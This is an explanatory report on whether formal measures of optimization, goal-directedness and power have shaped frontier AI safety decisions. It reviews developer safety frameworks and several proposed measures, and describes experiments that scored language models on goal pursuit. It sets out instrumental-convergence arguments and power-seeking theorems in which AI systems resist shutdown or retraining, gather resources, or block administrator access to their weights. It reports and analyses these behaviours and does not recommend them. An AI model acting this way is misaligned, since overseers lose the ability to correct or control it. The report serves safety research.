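# Whether formal measures of optimization or agency have informed AI safety decisions

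## What would count as a formal measure informing a safety decision

Formal measures of optimization and agency are mathematical quantities that researchers have proposed to measure how strongly a system steers toward particular outcomes, how far its behavior serves a goal, or how much power its actions give it. Most come from theoretical work on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models, and lately some governments, regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The question here is whether any of the proposed measures has changed one of those decisions.

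### Optimization and goal-directedness

To optimize is to push events toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Researchers measure the strength of the push, or optimization power, by how unlikely a default process, such as choosing actions at random, is to reach an outcome at least as good. If the default process does so only once in 1,024 tries, a system that does so reliably has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power.

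Goal-directedness, a related idea, is how far the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does, or how far the system uses its abilities for that goal. A system's optimization and goal-directedness can differ. A chess program optimizes very strongly over board positions but does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program. A language model agent with a computer and hours to finish a task can choose from many more ways to do it.

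Many arguments about AI risk depend on that wider choice. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and more time in operation. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal is therefore likely to pursue these things, even if nobody trained it to. Shutdown and retraining get in the way of almost any goal too, so a system pursuing the wrong one may resist correction. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Strength matters because a weak optimizer mostly does what its designers expected, while a strong one finds improbable solutions, including some that the designers never thought to rule out.

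The argument assumes a goal stable enough to plan around, but a language model's apparent aims can shift with the wording of its instructions. How far the argument applies to a given model is therefore partly an empirical question, which is much of the reason a measure is appealing. Developers already take the feared outcome seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for handling severe risks, includes the ability to resist shutdown and acquire resources in a research category. OpenAI does not yet track this ability as closely as biological or cyber risks because it considers its account of how the harm would occur still immature. One of the five conditions for closer tracking is that OpenAI can measure the capability, so a working measure would have an obvious use.

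### How developers reach a decision

The main tool in current practice is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three common approaches. In the least demanding, evaluators compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. In a more direct approach, they ask experts which missing skill keeps a novice from making, say, a biological weapon, and then test whether the model supplies that skill. In the most demanding, people attempt a simulated version of the attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how well the two groups do. All three approaches measure what a model can do, whereas many of the worries about goal-directed systems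 concern propensity, which is what a model tends to do.

Test results affect safety decisions through capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point where a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

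A safety framework is a developer's published document linking such thresholds to safeguards and to decisions on training and release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Developers can later tighten or weaken these commitments. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the earlier implication that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

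A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one before the general release of a model that reaches any of its critical thresholds. For risks from misaligned models, whose aims depart from what their developers intended, the safety case can draw on information about the model's propensities. A measure of agency could therefore inform a release decision as evidence in a safety case, even if no threshold uses it.

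Senior people inside the company make the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and a separate trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) described it in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach. Google's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", but elsewhere Google (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Among smaller developers, METR quotes policies that give the final decision to the chief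 scientist at Cohere and to the board or its risk committee at Naver.

These people all use judgment as well as scores. OpenAI's advisory group combines test results with what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A number can therefore influence a decision considerably even if no rule mentions it, so a study of influence has to look beyond the rules.

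### What counts as a formal measure

In this report, a formal measure is a quantity that yields a number for a particular system and is defined exactly enough that two people with the same access to a model would try to calculate the same thing. An agency measure is a formal measure of how much a system acts as an agent, whether it addresses optimization, goal-directedness or power. Agency measures require different inputs, and some are far easier to calculate for a toy problem than for a large language model.

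This definition excludes concepts described only in words. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems with a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation" and access to sensitive assets. It doesn't define a quantity for goal-directedness, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

The definition also excludes benchmark scores, which report how many of a fixed set of tasks a model completed. A score on a programming benchmark may rise because the model pursues a goal more persistently or because it knows more software libraries, and the score does not separate the two. Benchmarks can still drive decisions. Magic, a company developing coding models, committed to adding a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy once a model passed 50% accuracy on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and to doing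 so before substantial further development. METR notes that most of the other policies rely much less on quantitative benchmarks.

A mathematically abstract measure can still be useful in practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one quantity developers can track during training for early signs of growing ability. Perplexity has an exact definition and takes little compute to calculate. But it measures prediction, so a developer who acted on it would not be acting on a measure of agency.

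### Four degrees of influence

A formal measure can influence a decision in four ways, which differ in strength. The strongest is by setting a threshold. For example, a framework could forbid any model that scores above 0.6 on a stated measure of goal-directedness from running unattended on the developer's own servers. A score of 0.7 would then change what the company does, and the rule would be meaningless without the measure.

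A measure influences a decision more weakly when decision-makers cite its value as evidence. For example, a developer might state in a release report that its new model scored 0.2, lower than its predecessor, and cite both this score and adversarial testing results as grounds for judging the risk of sabotage low. It is harder to establish how much the score contributed in this case, since executives might have approved the release without it. A useful check is whether a much higher score would have forced them to argue differently.

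A formal measure can also influence a safety decision through the design of tests. Suppose an evaluation team reads a theoretical paper on power-seeking and finds that nobody can calculate the paper's quantity for a large language model. The team instead builds tasks in which the model can take more computing time than the job needs, and reports to the executives how often it does so. The measure has still prompted the team to collect evidence that would otherwise not exist.

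In the weakest case, the theory supplies only vocabulary. A policy writer who has read the same paper puts the word "power-seeking" into a threshold, but staff judge whether a model has crossed it by running ordinary coding tests, so the decision would have been the same if the writer had chosen another word.

A formal measure has informed a decision only if someone responsible for training or release used it. A developer's research team may define an agency measure, apply it to the company's own models and publish the results, but that alone reaches none of these degrees. The reason for using the measure also matters, particularly in training. Engineers who cap a formal quantity because they fear what a more heavily optimized model would do have used it to set a safety threshold, whether or not any policy mentions it. A cap meant only to keep a training run stable is an engineering choice.

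### What public documents can and cannot show

Almost all the available evidence consists of documents that developers and governments chose or were required to publish. Most of the deliberations behind them are not public. Finding no use of a measure in these documents therefore does not prove that nobody used it, and how strongly it suggests this depends on the degree of influence in question.

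The absence of a threshold for goal-directedness from developers' published frameworks is good evidence that no major company uses one. Staff can't apply a threshold unless it is written down, and developers publish their frameworks. In the passages that METR reproduces, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. A secret threshold for goal-directedness would probably conflict with that requirement.

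Evidence cited in a particular decision is somewhat easier to miss. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarize. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing the evaluations and other evidence it considered. An agency measure that decided a release should appear in these publications. However, Anthropic may redact material to meet legal obligations or to protect public safety, privacy or intellectual property, in which it includes training methods. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Its policy requires outside review when a report both covers a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate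 trust that shares in some approvals, requests one, but that review may be private. Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If a report doesn't mention an agency measure, the measure probably wasn't decisive, but it could have played a minor supporting role in the decision or a larger role in training.

Influence on test design is the hardest to trace. A paper that describes a new test may cite the theory behind it, but a conversation between a theorist and an evaluation team leaves no public record. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning only internally, where employees can request a summary. Vocabulary is easy to find in published policies, but "goal-directed" is also ordinary English, so a policy's author may not have taken it from a formal definition.

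Decisions by the US government are harder to examine than any of these. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finalized a framework for the reviews by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. In June the administration also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.

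Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Next Web reported that the government had classified its benchmarks for cyber capability and the threshold that determines which models are reviewed. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the organization's account of the suit, objects that the executive branch is choosing, without disclosing how, which products companies can release.

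The suit had produced no documents when last reported. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". These details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, and adds that it came despite an agreement reached with the nonprofit in September.

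The leaks describe cyber capabilities and national security, and nothing in them suggests a measure of optimization or agency. But a classified threshold could be based on almost any quantity, so we can conclude very little about this one decision-maker from the lack of public evidence. More evidence may come from companies. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). What outsiders learn from the audits, if anything, will depend on how much the auditors or the companies publish.

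## The formal measures and the inputs each one needs

To calculate an agency measure, an evaluator needs inputs such as a ranking of outcomes or a model of the world in which the system acts. Five proposals, published between 2006 and 2024, cover the main approaches. Their examples are chess, mazes and small simulated grids, where an evaluator can often list every outcome and every plausible goal. Nobody can write such a list for a language model with a computer and an internet connection.

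### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the simplest measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An evaluator needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and some way of measuring the space of outcomes. With a finite list, counting is enough:

bits of optimization = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

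A scheduling program that picks the 8th best of the 1,000 timetables it can produce would score log₂(1,000/8), or about 7.0 bits, because eight timetables are at least as good as its choice. Picking the best one would score about 10.0 bits.

Yudkowsky also treats the score as a measure of surprise. A result this good would come up about once in 125 tries if no optimizer were at work, so seeing one is evidence that something aimed for it.

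The score depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator lists. Suppose the evaluator adds 9,000 timetables to the scheduling problem, all worse than the original 1,000. The program picks the same timetable by the same method, but its score rises to log₂(10,000 ÷ 8), or about 10.3 bits. The evaluator could get the same effect without adding new possibilities by splitting each of the 992 worse timetables in the original list into about ten variants, say by the color of the paper.

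A default distribution removes this problem. It gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing, or does something standard, and the score is then how unlikely the default is to do at least as well. Variants of a timetable split its probability between them, and timetables that the default process never produces no longer affect the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of rival proposals on the forum LessWrong, adopts this version.

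But the score now depends on the default process. If that process lands among the best eight timetables half the time, the program has exerted 1 bit of optimization. If it does so once in a million runs, the program has exerted 19.9 bits by making the same choice. A commenter on the review argues that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default has to make tacos improbable in the desert. An evaluator who knows how improbable each outcome is has already worked out how hard the task is, which is close to what the evaluator wanted to measure.

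Another goal of the review is to find a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking doesn't contain this information, because the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, does contain it. But the function's scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a good measure should give the same answer on any scale.

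One candidate measure is the share of the default expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The choice of utility scale doesn't affect this share, but adding a terrible outcome with zero probability does. Another candidate builds on work by John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing utility is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, a quantity from information theory. Cross-entropy is measured in bits, but doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits even though the preferences stay the same. The review doesn't settle on a measure. Its authors later wrote out their requirements formally and found that no measure could meet all of them.

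Other objections concern what the score leaves out. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, asks for a fully defined and agreed measure, and nobody in the thread offers one. The original poster objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find and ignore how good it is. On this view, an AI would be nothing to fear if its solution took 10,000 more bits to find than a human's but was only slightly better. Another participant replies that such a problem leaves little room for improvement, and that the measure is right to separate difficulty from quality. A third objects that exhaustive search would get a perfect score given unlimited time. The reply is that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and a search that runs out of time achieves nothing.

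A harder objection to answer, from the same thread, is that the score ignores how difficult a solution is to compute. Finding the number that completes a sum is trivial, while no known method can efficiently find values that make any given logical formula true. But if the two problems are set up so that a random guess succeeds equally often, both solutions earn the same number of bits. A developer who looked only at the score couldn't tell a pocket calculator from a system with a remarkable and possibly dangerous ability.

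Yudkowsky acknowledged from the start that nobody could calculate exact optimization power for most real problems. He defended the idea as a "gold standard" for judging more practical methods, as exact probability theory is for reasoning under uncertainty. Alex Altair, who commented on the review while working on a theory of optimization, was mainly trying to clear up confusion about what optimization is. A definition can provide a standard or clear up confusion without anyone calculating a score. Used in these ways, it could affect a decision about a particular model only indirectly, through the tests or vocabulary people derive from it.

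### Universal intelligence

Two years before Yudkowsky's post, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had tried to measure ability across all tasks at once. They start from a definition in words: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, from tic-tac-toe to a complex world. The reward takes the place of a goal, so nobody has to guess what the agent wants. The score adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

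Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer. Simpler environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the others.

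Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no algorithm can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the reference computer. If the computer had a built-in instruction for playing chess, chess would become a simple environment and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter expect such changes to matter little for highly intelligent machines but accept that the ranking of simpler machines could change. They suggest replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, and they expect this to lead to practical tests.

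Even a perfect approximation of universal intelligence would measure ability rather than propensity. The environment gives the agent its goal through a reward, so a high score means the system can pursue almost any goal effectively. The score does not show what the system pursues when it receives no reward. In this respect, universal intelligence is closer to the benchmarks developers already run than to a measure of goal-directedness.

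### POWER and the power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument from instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and call their formal version POWER.

They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function says how much each state pays, and so plays the part of a goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a state s:

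POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for the goal R collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose every state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can only stay where it is, POWER is 1/2, the average of one random reward. If it can also move to one other state and remain there, it gets the larger of two random rewards, and POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, POWER is 3/4. POWER is a property of the situation, so two very different agents in the same state have the same POWER. To assess an agent, an evaluator has to compare the situations that its available actions lead to. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to more POWER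 than the alternative.

Calculating POWER requires a complete map of the environment and a probability distribution over goals. The result depends heavily on that distribution. For example, a dead end has the highest POWER if the only goal considered is to stay there.

Turner and colleagues get around this in their theorems by comparing each goal, expressed as a reward function, with rearrangements that assign the same rewards to different states. If the right-hand branch of a maze contains a copy of everything in the left-hand branch, plus something more, then each rearrangement that makes going left better can be paired with a different one that makes going right better. Going right is therefore better under at least as many rearrangements as going left. In this sense, most goals favor keeping options open. When the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, optimal policies also tend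 to end up in larger sets of final states.

The result on shutdown follows from this, because shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else. Avoiding it is therefore optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, but staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favor survival, including many unrelated to the normal score.

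Optimal actions don't always lead to greater POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment with two possible moves, one leading to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3. The move toward greater POWER is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals, so a high POWER score alone doesn't predict what even an ideal agent will do.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal, whereas developers try to choose good goals. Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and asks how far they support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

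Turner and colleagues offer an adjusted definition of power for agents that are not optimal. The original definition implies that anyone in a shop has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. The adjusted definition replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each goal, so an evaluator has to find out how the agent would act under every goal in the distribution.

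In a later interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Turner used the theorem to argue that maximizing an objective is an unnatural or improper frame for designing an advanced AI agent with the alignment properties people want. A training team could act on that argument without calculating POWER for any model, but the interview is not evidence that any team has.

### Agents and devices

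POWER assumes that there is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) asks when that assumption is justified. Two of the three researchers worked at DeepMind, an AI company now part of Google, so the question had at least reached a developer's research staff. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to describe a thing as having beliefs and goals when this helps to predict it. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what Newton's laws predict. But saying that the go-playing program AlphaGo "wants to win" describes it far more briefly than listing the numbers inside its neural network.

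The method compares two families of explanations for a record of behavior. A device responds mechanically to its inputs, and an agent chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal probability in advance and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behavior, averaged over the agent explanations with each weighted by its prior plausibility. D is the same average over the device explanations. The evaluator has to supply a weighted list of goals, a weighted list of devices, and a model of the environment good enough to work out the best actions for every goal.

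Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent explanation treated reaching each balloon as a possible goal. The device explanation based each move only on what was in front of the triangle and its previous move, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favored the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent.

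A wandering route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, gave odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 in favor of an agent. These odds were higher than those for the more efficient behavior, partly because the blue balloon was harder to reach by accident. The result therefore measures confidence that some goal is guiding the behavior, not how strongly the system pursues that goal.

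The result can also depend on what the evaluator assumes about goals. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the device explanation fitted much better, but the agent explanation fitted much better once they allowed for occasional changes of goal. This assumption would also matter when evaluating a language model with unstable aims.

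A general version of the method would need a way to weigh every possible device against every possible goal. Orseau and colleagues consider giving shorter and faster programs more weight. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because this weighting counts every step a device computes but not the planning in an agent explanation. To compensate, they suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for instance by doubling the penalty for length. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

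### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops Dennett's idea differently. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict what a system will do by assuming that it is pursuing a stated goal than by guessing at random.

The evaluator starts by writing the goal as a utility function. For each level of success that an agent could have, from the worst to the best, the evaluator then finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything beyond the goal, and covering every level means that a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Finally the evaluator picks the policy q from this family that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares it with a uniform guess among the n available actions:

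MEG = the highest average, over policies q in the family, of Σ [ln q(action) − ln(1/n)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and natural logarithms give a result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues explain the measure with a mouse that can run left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse runs toward the cheese 90% of the time, the policy in the family that predicts it best does the same. That policy's average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325, and a coin flip's is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, as in the paper, scores 0.19. A perfect mouse scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores zero.

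In this example, MEG equals ln 2 minus the entropy, or randomness, of the mouse's choice. This formula fails when a system has habits that the goal doesn't explain. Suppose there is a third move, as useless as running the wrong way, that the mouse never makes. A prediction based on the cheese alone has to divide the remaining 10% equally between the two useless moves. MEG is then 0.70 nats, whereas the formula, now ln 3 minus the entropy, would give 0.77.

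The third move also shows the same weakness as the extra timetables did. The mouse behaves exactly as before, but its score rises from 0.37 to 0.70 because the evaluator listed one more action it could have taken. MEG needs no default distribution over outcomes, but its baseline is random choice among the listed actions, so someone has to write the list. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that describing the decisions more coarsely or finely can change the result.

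MEG improves on the earlier proposals in other ways. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, but an evaluator who objects can make the score negative when performance is worse than random.

The published MEG experiments ran on a laptop. They used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent earns 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff and loses 1 everywhere else, while a wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied how often the agent departed from its best action. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats when the agent departed 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50% and nearly zero at 80%.

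They also calculated a version for unknown goals, which searches a large class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behavior. At the 10% rate, this version gave 26.1 nats, about eleven times the score for the true reward. The two calculations used the same agent behavior and differed only in the set of candidate goals.

In the second experiment the agent always acted optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The general decline makes sense because more policies reach an easy goal by accident, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and looked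 as if it wanted only those.

With a one-square goal, the search for an unknown goal found a best score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. The best-fitting goal should fit at least as well as any particular one, so the search probably got stuck before finding it. MacDermott and colleagues describe the search's result as a lower bound for this reason. If this happens in an environment with only 40 squares, evaluators should be cautious about treating a low score from a more complicated one as reassurance.

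A low score can also mislead because MEG may miss a system's goal altogether if the evaluator leaves out something the system cares about. Including too much can inflate the score. If the evaluator allows goals about a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. They add that scores can change when circumstances do, which makes it harder to predict from tests how a model will behave after release.

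In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples can be answered. For example, they imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it runs, so moving randomly looks the same as seeking the black hole. But if every action has the same expected utility, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero, which seems right.

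Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each goal has a different utility function and may give a different score, and watching the mouse in one maze isn't enough to determine which to use. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method models only one agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation needed by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A language model in use also interacts constantly with people and other software.

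Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well somebody's formal model fits a system. This challenges the measures less than it sounds, because Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in appropriate settings, but to study safety they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, without first defining a goal.

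### Finding the inputs for a language model

| Measure | What the evaluator must supply | Availability for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization | A preference ordering and a default distribution over outcomes | For narrow tasks with a stated goal |
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments, weighted by complexity | Not available; a sample of simple environments could stand in |
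| POWER | A full map of the environment and a distribution over goals | Only in very small simulated environments |
| Agents and devices | An environment model, with weighted lists of goals and devices | Goals for narrow tasks; no agreed list of devices |
| MEG | One or more candidate goals, a list of actions and an environment for trying out policies | In small simulated tasks |

The easiest way to obtain a preference ordering is to assign one. For example, an evaluator can tell the model to fix a bug in a program, rank the outcomes by how well the program then works, and measure the model against that ranking. The known-goal version of MEG works this way, as does a later measure by Everitt and colleagues that also accounts for the model's capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes comparing a model's behavior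 with an optimal policy for a candidate goal as a common behavioral test.

This approach replaces an unknown goal with a known one, but the safety concern is mostly about goals that nobody assigned. A model could score highly on repairing the program whether or not it would resist retraining. A participant in the 2012 discussion called finding out an agent's own goal one of the great unsolved problems of the field. Another suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and taking the highest result, but then realized that everything would count as a perfect optimizer for obeying the laws of physics.

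An evaluator can instead test for one alarming goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its weights, the numbers set during training. An evaluator could record whether the model blocks access on a simulated server and calculate MEG for that outcome alone. The result would cover only the goal the evaluator thought of, in the situations the server could simulate.

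A default distribution for text is easy to specify but hard to justify. If the default is a process that types letters and spaces at random, producing one particular 100-character sentence counts as about 475 bits of optimization, nearly all of which come from the text being English. An earlier version of the same model would be a more sensible default. Developers have such versions, and during training they often calculate the KL divergence between the old and new ones. This measures how much the two versions differ in what they are likely to write, but it does not use a ranking of the outputs.

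How hard it is to model an environment depends on its scale. A simulated computer meets MEG's requirement for an environment in which to run other policies, because an evaluator can restart it as often as they like. But it has too many possible states for anyone to work out the best action in each, which POWER and the exact calculation of MEG both require. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be intractable in settings with many variables. An evaluator also can't replay a conversation with a real user under a different policy to see what would have happened.

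Language models also complicate the comparison between agents and devices. A developer already has a complete mechanical description of its model, the network itself, and no list of goals could predict the model's behavior better. But this description contains billions of numbers, so any penalty for length counts heavily against it. Whether the model is classified as an agent would then depend largely on the size of the penalty, which the theory lets the observer choose.

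POWER for imperfect agents may be easier to estimate than the original version. An evaluator could start a model from the same point in a simulated office network, give it a few hundred different instructions and average how well it does. Comparing that average with the average after the model has obtained an administrator's password would measure how much the password increased its power. The evaluator would still have to choose the instructions, and a different set could give a different result.

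## Experiments that measured goal-directedness in language models

In most published experiments, evaluators give a language model a goal and see how well the model pursues it. Some experiments compare the model's behavior with its own abilities, and others compare it with the best possible plan, the rules of a simulated workplace, or the model's other attempts at the same question.

### Effort compared with ability

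A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG can't separate the two, since it measures only how well a goal predicts behavior. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so. Four of the seven researchers worked at Google DeepMind. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as a fraction called GD:

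GD = (actual return − random return) ÷ (best return possible with the model's own abilities − random return)

The return is the total reward a model earns on a task. Suppose a model averages 15 points, random choices average 12, and the model would average 16 if it fully used its abilities. Its GD is (15 − 12)/(16 − 12), or 0.75. A more capable model that could average 20 but also earned 15 would have a GD of 0.375, because it leaves more of its ability unused. A score above 1 means that the evaluator has underestimated what the model can do.

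The 16 is the difficult number to obtain, because nobody can observe a model's performance at full effort. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by splitting each task into steps, testing the model on each step alone, and simulating how the whole task would go if the model did every step that well.

The tasks take place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters tall. In the simplest task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors drawn from that test to the true heights and picks the two blocks that look tallest. The average result over 10,000 simulated runs is the best expected return possible with the model's measuring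 ability.

| Task | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measures blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower | No model clearly reached full goal-directedness |
| Cognitive effort | Divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models reached it |
| Plan and execute | Also builds the towers, despite random disruptions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high; GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower |
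| Combined | Measures, plans and builds | No model clearly reached it on average |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and step. They left out reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. They also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. These were mostly runs by smaller models, and excluding them may have raised those models' scores, since drifting off task could be a sign of weak goal-directedness.

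Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

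The length of the conversation was not the main cause of the decline. Models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of, so Everitt and colleagues tested this explanation by leading the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task.

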